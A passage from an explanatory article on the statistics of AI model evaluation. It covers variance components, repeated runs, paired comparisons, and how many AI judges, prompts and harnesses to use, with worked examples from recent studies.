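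The formula requires both variance components, but one run per task can't separate them. For pass-or-fail scores, $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2$ always equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average success rate. A model that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest has only between-task variance, while a model with an even chance on every task has only within-task variance, yet both produce the same kind of single-run data. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, makes a similar point about comparing several models. With one run per model on each task, an evaluator can't tell whether a model is unusually strong on a particular task or was lucky.

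A small pilot can separate the two. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per task. To test this, they estimated the limit on repetition from half the problems and compared it with the other half. The average error was between 0.18 and 0.27, and the typical limit exceeded 1 by only 0.34, so the estimate is rough. It is still usually good enough for choosing between one run and five, because precision changes little near the best design.

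### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The last two columns of the table correspond to two targets in the NIST report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the first term of the variance formula disappears, leaving $\sigma_w^2/(nr)$.

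Running 100 tasks four times each can therefore be a poor design or a good one. Its standard error is 4.3 points for generalized accuracy and 1.5 for benchmark accuracy. A company checking whether a software update has broken any of its 100 standard customer requests has good reason to use the benchmark figure, but someone claiming that a model is good at programming needs the generalized one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that most evaluations are meant to measure generalized accuracy, and that a fixed set of questions is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions.

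Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the results, compares ways of calculating confidence intervals. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. On GPQA Diamond, its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

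The report's preferred method is a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. It gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy but requires extra assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one on reading simple tables and the other on judging logical arguments. Results on individual table questions were more consistent from run to run, but the table questions differed more from one another. Repeating questions would therefore help more on the logic part, while adding questions would help more on the table part.

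A common mistake is to treat every run as an independent question. Zhou and colleagues show that this gives the wrong interval for both generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy. When they pooled 495 scores per model, from five runs on each of 99 problems, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for generalized accuracy and twice as wide as necessary for benchmark accuracy. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the same pooled formula for the standard error, although it contradicts the variance split they give later in their paper.

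Sometimes the goal is to estimate accuracy on the benchmark itself, but the budget doesn't cover every task. If the evaluator randomly samples $n$ of the benchmark's $N_0$ tasks, the between-task term is multiplied by $1-n/N_0$, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives for a similar design. In the worked example, sampling 100 tasks from a benchmark of 400 and running each four times gives a standard error of 3.8 points. Running all 400 once takes the same number of runs and gives a standard error of 1.5 points. For this goal, repeating tasks makes sense only after every task has been run once, unless each new task carries a fixed cost.

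### How much agents vary from run to run

Many agent benchmarks are small and fixed, so evaluators soon run out of new tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores change when the same tasks are repeated. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for an agent to fix. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations through the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 runs in total.

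For each combination, the lowest and highest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. A two- or three-point improvement that a developer reports from one pass through the benchmark may therefore be luck. The standard deviations were smaller, at 0.7 to 1.8 points with a median of 1.5, because the range of ten scores is typically about three times their standard deviation.

These figures describe uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, since every pass used the same 500 tasks. They can also be used to estimate the variance components. One combination solved 34.4% of the tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, half of the total variance. Spending ten times as much to run ten passes instead of one would reduce the standard error of that agent's benchmark accuracy from 1.5 points to 0.5, but would reduce the standard error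 of its generalized accuracy only from 2.1 points to 1.6.

The same agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. Many tasks therefore had mixed results, unlike most of the LeetCode problems. Bjarnason and colleagues traced the differences to very small choices early in the runs. Two runs on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one example, two runs were identical for 93 tokens before a slight difference in wording. In one run, the agent then searched a single file and failed, while in the other it searched a whole directory and fixed the problem.

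Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model always choose its most likely next word. For one combination, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Another combination's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who lowered the temperature just to get a steadier score would have measured a much weaker agent.

Miller had warned against this practice on theoretical grounds. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If it always gives its more likely answer, each chance becomes 0 or 1. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repetition can't reduce it. For questions with a one-word answer, Miller suggests reading the model's probability for the correct word. That removes the within-task variance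 without changing the model's behaviour, but it doesn't work for agents or models that reason before they answer.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many passes an evaluator needs to detect a real improvement with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. With the median standard deviation, a two-point improvement takes nine passes per agent and a one-point improvement takes 36. Comparing two agents to within two points on 500 tasks therefore takes 9,000 runs. A ten-point improvement needs only one pass, so repeating each task many times is worthwhile only when the expected difference is small. Even then, the test only shows that one agent is better on these 500 tasks.

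### When new tasks resemble old ones

The variance formula assumes that each new task is an independent draw. Benchmark builders often save money by writing several versions of one problem or taking many tasks from the same software project, which breaks this assumption. If $m$ tasks share each source and their scores have correlation $\rho$, the interviewer formula applies, and the variance is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as large as with independent tasks.

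Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. The standard deviation of scores between samples of 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so ten problems from each of ten templates were worth only about 13 independent problems. The usual 95% confidence intervals, which ignored the templates, contained the target in only 51% of samples.

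The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variance in a typical agent's results. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects rather than the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 points to 9.0, so the 40 tasks were only as precise as about 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

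If earlier results are public, an evaluator can use them to check for this without paying for a pilot. Qiu used ten randomly chosen past submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict how much precision a new evaluation would lose by concentrating on a few projects. When the evaluation covered two or more projects, the prediction came within 3% of the typical result for the other 119 submissions. Cheap variants can still help test whether a model has memorised a problem, but their low price doesn't make them good substitutes for new tasks.

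### Estimating a score and certifying its precision

One run per task is enough for a valid interval around generalized accuracy, because the spread of scores across tasks already includes both between-task and within-task variation. A valid interval around benchmark accuracy is harder to get, because its uncertainty comes only from within-task variation, which can't be estimated from a single run of each task.

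Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, develop a method to address this difficulty. They consider a plan of 880 coding tasks with five runs each, and define the target as the average of all 4,400 outcomes. If a model's five outcomes always agree within a task, one run of each task gives the exact score. But the evaluator can't tell from those runs that the outcomes agree, because the same 880 results could have come from a model whose runs often differ, in which case the score might be noticeably wrong. An interval with guaranteed coverage has to allow for both possibilities. Cheng and colleagues prove that with one run per task on a benchmark of this size, the average width of such an interval must sometimes be at least about one point, even when the estimate has no error.

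Their solution is to use part of the budget to check for disagreement. With 1,100 runs, the evaluator runs all 880 tasks once and then reruns a random 220, choosing them before seeing any results. The estimate is the average of the task averages. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, few of the unobserved runs are likely to disagree either, so the evaluator can justify a narrower interval.

The paper's main theorems describe how quickly the interval can shrink as a benchmark grows, in the favourable case where all planned runs of each task agree. With one run per task, quadrupling the number of tasks halves the interval's width. If the evaluator also repeats a fixed share of the tasks, such as 25%, quadrupling the number of tasks reduces the width to a quarter. Cheng and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor, even one that uses early results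 to choose the next run.

An evaluator with no money for extra runs can also skip a small random group of tasks, about 30 of the 880, and spend the savings on repeats. With this approach, quadrupling the number of tasks narrows the interval to a little over a third of its original width. The interval narrows faster than it would if every task were run once, but more slowly than if the evaluator paid for repeats on a fixed share of tasks.

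Cheng and colleagues tested the method on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, for 16 model configurations. For each configuration, they repeatedly drew 1,100 of the 4,400 outcomes, either with their design or uniformly at random, and compared the average widths of the 95% intervals. Their design gave narrower intervals for 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. It needed a median of 1,100 runs to reach an average width of four points, compared with 1,760 for random sampling.

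| Tasks run twice, of 880 | Median width relative to random sampling | Configurations with narrower intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 0 of 16 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 9 of 16 |
| 88 | 0.81 | 14 of 16 |
| 220 | 0.69 | 15 of 16 |
| 440 | 0.67 | 14 of 16 |
| 880 | 0.68 | 14 of 16 |

In the first row, which has no repeats, the design's mean squared error was already about 89% lower than random sampling's, yet its interval was 56% wider. The estimate was good, but the evaluator couldn't demonstrate that without repeats. Most of the design's advantage in interval width came with the first 220 repeats.

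Random sampling is a fairly weak baseline because a random quarter of the outcomes leaves about 24% of the tasks without any runs, which accounts for much of the difference in mean squared error. Analysing the same 1,100 results with and without the count of disagreements is a better test of the repeats themselves. Using the count reduced the median width by more than half.

The method did less well on the recorded agent runs from Bjarnason and colleagues. When Cheng and colleagues applied it to those runs, counting up to two attempts as one unit, it gave narrower intervals than random sampling in only 6 of 144 comparisons. This is probably largely because results vary more between repeated agent runs than on LiveCodeBench, where all five runs agreed on 89% of the tasks in typical configurations. Skipping tasks also did not help at realistic sizes, despite the favourable theory. On LiveCodeBench,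 it made the intervals about 30% wider than random sampling did at every budget they tested.

The guarantee covers only the 4,400 planned outcomes. An evaluator who wants the average over all possible future runs of the same 880 tasks would have to extend the interval by about two points at each end and accept a further 5% risk of missing the true value. The evaluator would also have to add the between-task variance to estimate generalized accuracy.

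### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Evaluators often care less about a model's score than about whether it beats another model. Running both on the same tasks makes that comparison cheaper, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other and much of the between-task variation cancels. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the two models' chances of passing a task. Using Miller's result, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

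$$\frac{\sigma_{b,A}^2+\sigma_{b,B}^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_A,p_B)}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{w,A}^2+\sigma_{w,B}^2}{nr}.$$

If the two models were tested on separate sets of tasks, the covariance term would be zero. Pairing can reduce only the first part of the formula, because the random variation in one model's runs is unrelated to the variation in the other's. If the target is the difference in benchmark accuracy, the first part is absent, so pairing has no benefit.

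Suppose two models both have variance components of 0.16 and 0.09, as in the first example. On 95% of the tasks, both models have the same chance of success, either 0.9 or 0.1. On the rest, one model has a 0.9 chance and the other a 0.1 chance. If each model runs 400 different tasks once, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.5 points. If both run the same 400 tasks, the standard error is 2.3 points. Matching that precision with separate tasks would take about 2.4 times as many runs.

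Pairing also changes the best number of repeats. In this example, it reduces the between-task variance of the difference to 0.032, while the within-task variance is 0.18. The ratio of within-task to between-task variance rises from 0.56 to 5.6, so $r^*$ is about three times as large. The builder with ten models should run each task two or three times to measure each model's score, but seven or eight times to compare the models. If new tasks are free, one run of each is still best.

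Using question-level results from more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the within-task part of a paired difference was usually larger than the between-task part. The between-task part can be larger at low temperatures, where models are more consistent. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison of two models with separate samples needs a gap of about 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing the questions or averaging many runs reduces that to about eight points, and doing both reduces it to between two and four.

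Repeating each task helps most when comparing closely related models. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same version of a model. The between-task standard error of the difference was about a sixth of the within-task standard error, so averaging 36 runs of each task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value. Repeats are therefore much more valuable to a developer testing small changes to one model on a fixed benchmark than to someone measuring a single model's general ability.

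Paired comparisons can't make up for having too few tasks. Zhou and colleagues used them on their 99 problems and still could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed finished benchmarks to find how many tasks an evaluator needs to reliably reach the same conclusion about two agents as with the full set. A small fraction of the tasks was enough for AppWorld and tau-bench, two tests of tool-using agents. SWE-bench Verified needed nearly all its tasks, and 95% of the smaller SWE-bench Lite was not enough.

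Paired analysis requires each model's score on every task. If a developer has released those scores for an older model, an outside auditor can run only the new model and pair its results with the old ones, as long as the harness and scorer are the same. This halves the number of runs, and the pairing reduces the error.

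## How many judges, prompts and harnesses should an evaluation use?

An evaluator who tests a model on hundreds of tasks, or runs each task several times, may still use only one AI judge, one wording of the instructions and one harness. Each of these choices can push every score in the same direction. Adding tasks doesn't reduce that error, because the scores on the new tasks contain it too.

Suppose a model passes half its tasks, and judges differ in leniency. The score from a randomly chosen judge has a standard deviation of 3 points around the average over all suitable judges. An evaluator who uses one judge and reports the usual 95% interval gets these results:

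| Tasks | Reported standard error (points) | Actual standard error (points) | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 25% |

The interval converges on the score this one judge would give over an unlimited number of tasks. That is the right target for someone who cares only about this judge's verdict, but most people who read a safety score assume that another reasonable judge would have given about the same one.

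### Total Evaluation Error, step by step

Researchers can use Messing's Total Evaluation Error framework to measure such errors and predict how much a different design would reduce them. The framework adapts generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Education researchers use that theory to find out how much a pupil's mark depends on the questions and the examiner.

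The evaluator first runs a crossed pilot, in which every judge scores every response several times under every wording of the instructions. Without crossing, one judge might score only easy tasks and another only hard ones, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether lower scores came from a stricter judge or harder tasks.

A statistical model then splits the variation in the pilot scores into components for tasks, judges, prompts and their interactions. The task-by-judge component is large when judges disagree about particular responses, and the prompt-by-judge component is large when a new wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient. The remaining variation is mostly noise between repeated calls.

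The last step is to project the variance of the average score under designs that nobody has run yet. For $n$ tasks, $J$ judges, $P$ prompts and $q$ repeated calls, a shortened version of Messing's formula is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_J^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_{TJ}^2}{nJ}+\frac{\sigma_{TP}^2}{nP}+\frac{\sigma_{PJ}^2}{PJ}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nPJq}.$$

The formula divides each variance component by the number of levels the design averages over. With one judge and one prompt, the variance can't fall below $\sigma_J^2+\sigma_P^2+\sigma_{PJ}^2$, however many tasks the evaluator adds. The full version also has terms for sampling temperature.

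### A projection by hand

Messing applied the framework to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for this work. The data came from the safety test mentioned earlier, in which three AI judges scored 141 responses under five prompts, eight times each. Most of the variation came from borderline cases where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

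In this full design, differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, differences between tasks 20.8%, the task-by-judge component 16.7% and the prompt-by-judge component 12.4%. Everything else made up the remaining 6.3%. Repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%.

These shares are enough for a rough projection. Let the variance of the full design be 100. The judge component is 43.8 after division by three judges, so with one judge it would be 131.4. The prompt-by-judge component is 12.4 after division by 15 combinations, so with one judge and one prompt it would be 186. If the small remainder stays the same, the total for one judge and one prompt is

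$$3(43.8)+3(16.7)+20.8+15(12.4)+6.3=394.6.$$

For three judges and three prompts it is

$$43.8+16.7+20.8+\tfrac{15}{9}(12.4)+6.3=108.3.$$

The standard error therefore falls by $1-\sqrt{108.3/394.6}$, or 48%. Messing's complete calculation, which includes the noise between calls, gives 49%. This design costs nine times as much as the original. The full design costs 120 times as much and reduces the standard error by only another 5%.

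The same arithmetic can compare other ways to spend the money:

| Design | Judge calls | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 141 tasks, 1 judge, 1 prompt | 141 | – |
| 423 tasks, 1 judge, 1 prompt | 423 | 6% |
| 141 tasks, 1 judge, 3 prompts | 423 | 17% |
| 141 tasks, 3 judges, 1 prompt | 423 | 38% |
| 141 tasks, 3 judges, 3 prompts | 1,269 | 48% |
| 141 tasks, 9 judges, 1 prompt | 1,269 | 59% |

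Tripling the number of judges helps about six times as much as tripling the number of tasks, and adding tasks also brings the cost of producing more responses. The last row is the least certain because it assumes that six more judges would differ from one another in the same way as the first three.

All these figures are projections of how much the average would vary. Messing had no correct labels for the responses, so the experiment can't show which judge was right. Since version 1.2, AILuminate has used a single evaluator, trained by MLCommons, that always gives the same score to the same response. This removes the noise between calls, which was negligible anyway, but not any systematic leniency.

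### When tasks matter more than judges

The best design can be quite different when there is an answer key. Messing tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with four prompts. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%.

Messing then compared three ways of allocating the same number of calls. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the framework's plan did. Asking as many questions as possible once each worked well until the 200 questions ran out, and then the error stopped falling. The framework's plan also added questions first, but it added new prompts once the questions ran out. At large budgets, its error was about half that of asking each question once. An evaluator with a plentiful supply of questions would gain much less from the framework's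 plan.

The third experiment used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three judges scored each match under five prompts. When Messing used only one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% interval had reasonable coverage at 100 matches, but coverage fell to 78% at 2,000. The framework's intervals kept coverage at 95% or above.

The true value in this test was the average of the same three judges and five prompts, so the test didn't measure whether the judges agree with people. Messing checked that separately. When the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, averaging over judges and prompts raised their agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. When they chose between the two answers directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

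### Judges for comparing models

If the same judge scores two models, its general leniency cancels out of the difference between them. The largest component in the AILuminate data therefore matters for a claim that 94% of responses are safe, but not for a claim that one model is safer than another. A judge's tendency to favour a particular model doesn't cancel, and Messing acknowledges that the framework leaves out this model-by-judge interaction.

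Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it with 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each, on four sets of tasks. Anand reports reliability, the share of the variance in systems' scores that reflects consistent differences between systems, and uses the conventional target of 0.8. With one judge and unlimited tasks, reliability can't exceed

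$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the system-by-judge component.

For MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, this limit was 0.60 when Anand included all nine judges, and reaching 0.8 with 30 tasks would have taken 25 judges. Three of the nine were unusual choices, such as a deliberately weak model. With only the six current judges, the limit rose to just under 0.80 and the number needed fell to five. The other three sets of tasks needed between one and three current judges.

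Changing the judge's prompt was cheaper than adding judges. Most of Anand's tests used a general rubric with a 0–5 scale. MT-Bench's own instructions use a 1–10 scale and include reference answers for some questions. On matched data, switching to MT-Bench's instructions cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

Asking a judge which of two answers was better worked best, with a limit of 0.986, so one judge was enough. That test covered only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its uncertainty range was above every limit that Anand found for rubric scores. However, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw their answer first, so an evaluator should show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

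### How many harnesses?

Messing counts each agent harness as a different prompt, because the harness determines the instructions, the tools and the working loop. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, has results for 17 models under six harnesses, from 22,198 runs. The published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

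The standard deviation of the model-by-harness component was 3.5 points. If an evaluator compares two models in one harness, this component alone gives the difference a standard deviation of 4.9 points, or a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points. Averaging over six harnesses would reduce that margin to about ±4 points.

Other studies differ on how much the harness matters. *How good is your harness?* also analysed Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that picking the best harness improved results about as much as picking the best model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a software benchmark on which the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model moved them by 29.4. But in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), changing the harness moved the pass rate by at most 8 points, although token costs differed 40-fold.

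Part of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses the researchers chose. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and reruns for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness did, but the harness mattered more when only three of the five models were included. An estimate of the harness's effect is therefore specific to the models and harnesses in the study.

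No harness was best across all 20 combinations of model and task type, and the leading harness was clearly ahead of the second in only two of them. On two of the four task types, the harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave an answer at all than in how good its answers were.

The right number depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A company testing its own product needs only that product's harness. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* recommends a single standard harness for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. A standard harness is cheap and easy to reproduce, but the ranking may partly reflect how well each model suits that harness. Claiming that one model is generally the better agent requires testing with several harnesses.

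An evaluator can use several harnesses without adding runs by spreading the repeat runs across them. Suppose the budget covers five runs of each of the 89 tasks, the within-task variance is 0.11 and the model-by-harness standard deviation is 3.5 points. The standard error from these two sources is 3.8 points with all five runs in one harness, and 2.2 points with one run in each of five harnesses. Using five harnesses requires setting up four more, and their token use may differ.

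An evaluator who can use only one harness should at least name it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case where changing only the harness raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

### Reporting the best of many variants

Judge and prompt noise also gives developers something to exploit. If a developer submits $K$ equally good variants and publishes only the best score, the expected gain is

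$$E[\max(Z_1,\ldots,Z_K)]\times\sigma,$$

where the $Z$s are independent standard normal variables and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in a score. The first factor is about 2.0 for 27 variants, the number of private Llama 4 versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before launch.

Messing estimated the gain from 27 variants by resampling the Arena matches. The results are in Elo points, Arena's rating scale. A model with a 56-point lead wins about 58% of the time. The second column shows the projected gain at 3,464 votes per model, the typical number at launch.

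| Scoring method | Gain in Messing's data (Elo) | Gain with 3,464 votes per model (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

Averaging across judges and prompts works because it reduces $\sigma$. It cut the gain by 43% in Messing's data, where a typical model had only 163 matches. More votes reduce the noise from the choice of matches but not the noise from using a single judge and prompt, so the advantage of averaging grows with the number of votes.

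The figures for AI judges assume that the noise from judges and prompts varies between a developer's attempts, as it can when the developer runs a public benchmark in-house and tries different settings. If a leaderboard uses the same published judge for everyone, that judge's general leniency helps all 27 variants equally, so the gain from selecting the best one should be smaller. Averaging doesn't remove the gain in either case, but requiring developers to publish every score would address the selection directly.

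Harness design offers the same opportunity. *Meta-Harness* (2026) used an automated search to find a good harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0, then reported a score of 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 89 tasks. The paper describes this as standard practice and explains that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split. The score is still likely higher than the harness would achieve on new tasks.

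*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variance, more than its architecture did. This may reflect differences in training skill as well as selective submission, and the study can't separate the two.

### More judge calls where scores vary most

So far every response has received the same number of judge calls. But a judge may rate a simple factual answer the same way every time and an essay on leadership differently on each call. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes giving more calls to responses whose ratings vary more, like the essay, to keep the largest error in any single response's score as small as possible.

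If the variances are known, their algorithm, ROBIN, always gives the next call to the response with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the judge's scores for response $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of calls so far. With a budget of $B$ calls, this leads to

$$n_i\approx B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

Saha and colleagues prove that the largest error is then, with high probability, at most about $\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_j^2/B}$ times a slowly growing logarithmic factor.

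For example, suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1 for one response and 3 for another, and the evaluator can make 40 calls. Splitting the calls evenly gives standard errors of 0.22 and 0.67. ROBIN uses 4 calls on the first response and 36 on the second, which makes both standard errors 0.5.

This doesn't help an evaluator who only wants the average score. The average of the two scores has a standard error of 0.35 under both plans, and the plans tie for any number of responses. The square-root rule gives 10 and 30 calls, which lowers the standard error of the average to 0.32. ROBIN is useful when the individual scores matter, for example when a developer uses them to select training examples.

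In practice the variances are unknown, so a second algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, starts with an equal number of calls for every response and then uses deliberately high estimates of each variance. Saha and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for it. They tested it on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, with two small models judging four qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. The judges had already scored each response 30 times for each quality, and the algorithm drew from these stored scores.

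When GPT-4.1 nano judged helpfulness, equal allocation had a largest error of 0.29 after 100,000 calls, while ROBIN-HOOD reached 0.27 after 50,000. The paper concludes that ROBIN-HOOD roughly halves the number of calls needed. At the same budget, it beat equal allocation in all eight combinations of judge and quality, but with half the calls it matched equal allocation in only four.

The method is also sensitive to the length of the starting phase. About 20 calls per response worked well, but with about 11 the advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000 calls. The theorem requires a much longer start, nearly 400 calls per response in this experiment, which would have used about four times the larger budget. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover the good results, which depended on tuning the length of the starting phase.

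*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices. If every judge is right on average and they differ only in noise, the best plan scores each response using only the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. For example, if one judge costs 1 unit per call and has a variance of 4, and another costs 3 units and has a variance of 1, the products are 4 and 3, so the second judge is the better choice. A budget of 12 units buys four calls to the second judge, which give a variance of 0.25, or twelve calls to the first, which give 0.33. Splitting the budget equally between the two judges gives 0.29.

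Lee and colleagues' algorithm estimates the variances in a pilot and then allocates the remaining calls. They prove that for large budgets no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. In simulations with ten judges and tests on HelpSteer2 with three, the algorithm beat equal allocation and came close to an allocation made with the variances known in advance. The three judges in the HelpSteer2 tests had equal prices, so only the simulations tested the trade-off between price and noise.

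This advice differs from Messing's because the two start from different assumptions. The judges in the AILuminate experiment differed systematically, so spending the whole budget on the most consistent one would have left that judge's own degree of leniency in the score. Lee and colleagues say that their assumption may be a reasonable approximation after calibration. On HelpSteer2, their errors levelled off above zero as the budget grew, which they suggest may be because the judges' average scores differed from the true ones.

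### A small pilot can mislead

Three judges are a small sample of all the judges an evaluator might have used. If judges' average scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the value estimated from three judges, which is too wide for a precise projection.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar problem with prompts. In its simulations, estimates of the prompt component from studies with three wordings were correct on average, but any single estimate was imprecise.

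Messing's intervals may also be too narrow for claims about new judges. The framework divides the squared differences between judges by the number of judges rather than by that number minus one. With three judges, this makes the estimated variance between judges a third smaller than the standard estimate. The framework also multiplies the standard error by 1.96, but an interval based on only three judges would need a multiplier of 4.3.

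The choice of prompts can greatly change the share of variance attributed to them. Messing left out a fifth MMLU prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of its responses were cut off. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Messing's rule is that all prompts in a pilot must set the same task and require the same answer format.

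Too few repeated calls can make a judge look more sensitive to wording than it is, because the same prompt gets different scores by chance. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, correcting for this chance variation cut one model's estimated prompt effect from 0.072 to 0.007 on one benchmark. The opposite error occurs when software reuses saved answers. Anand found that 99.8% of repeated calls had at first returned an identical saved response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

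Pilots are more reliable for ranking improvements than for predicting exact standard errors. In Messing's simulations, the framework correctly identified the most useful single change every time under its standard assumptions. In a separate test, a pilot one-eighth the size of the full study led to the same general advice as the full study.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A pilot of this kind can't detect a mistake that all the judges share. If three judges all pass the same unsafe response, the statistical model has no disagreement to attribute to them, so it attributes the mistake to the task.

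Such mistakes are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to label how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the interviewer formula, nine such judges carry as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges could not raise that figure above 2.6. The first five judges provided 90% of the information that all nine did. On one dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best single judge.

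Accurate judges can still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open-weight models and three Gemini models raised that number to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%.

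Faulty tasks cause shared errors too. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. Running the faulty tasks in more harnesses would have given a more precise average of scores that were too low. To find such errors, an evaluator has to check the tasks or compare the scores with expert labels.

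## When is accurate scoring worth its price?

Expert labels are expensive, so an evaluator needs to know when a cheap scorer's bias does more harm than a smaller sample would. If a scorer with bias $b$ grades $n$ answers, and a share $p$ of them pass, the mean squared error is about $b^2+p(1-p)/n$. The two terms are equal when

$$n=\frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}.$$

For a score near 50% and a bias of 3 points, the cheap scorer's sampling error equals its bias at 0.25/0.0009, or about 278 answers. With more answers, bias is the larger part of the error. The cheap scorer's error can't fall below 3 points, and about 278 unbiased expert labels would match that.

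| Scorer's bias (points) | Answers at which bias overtakes sampling error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 |
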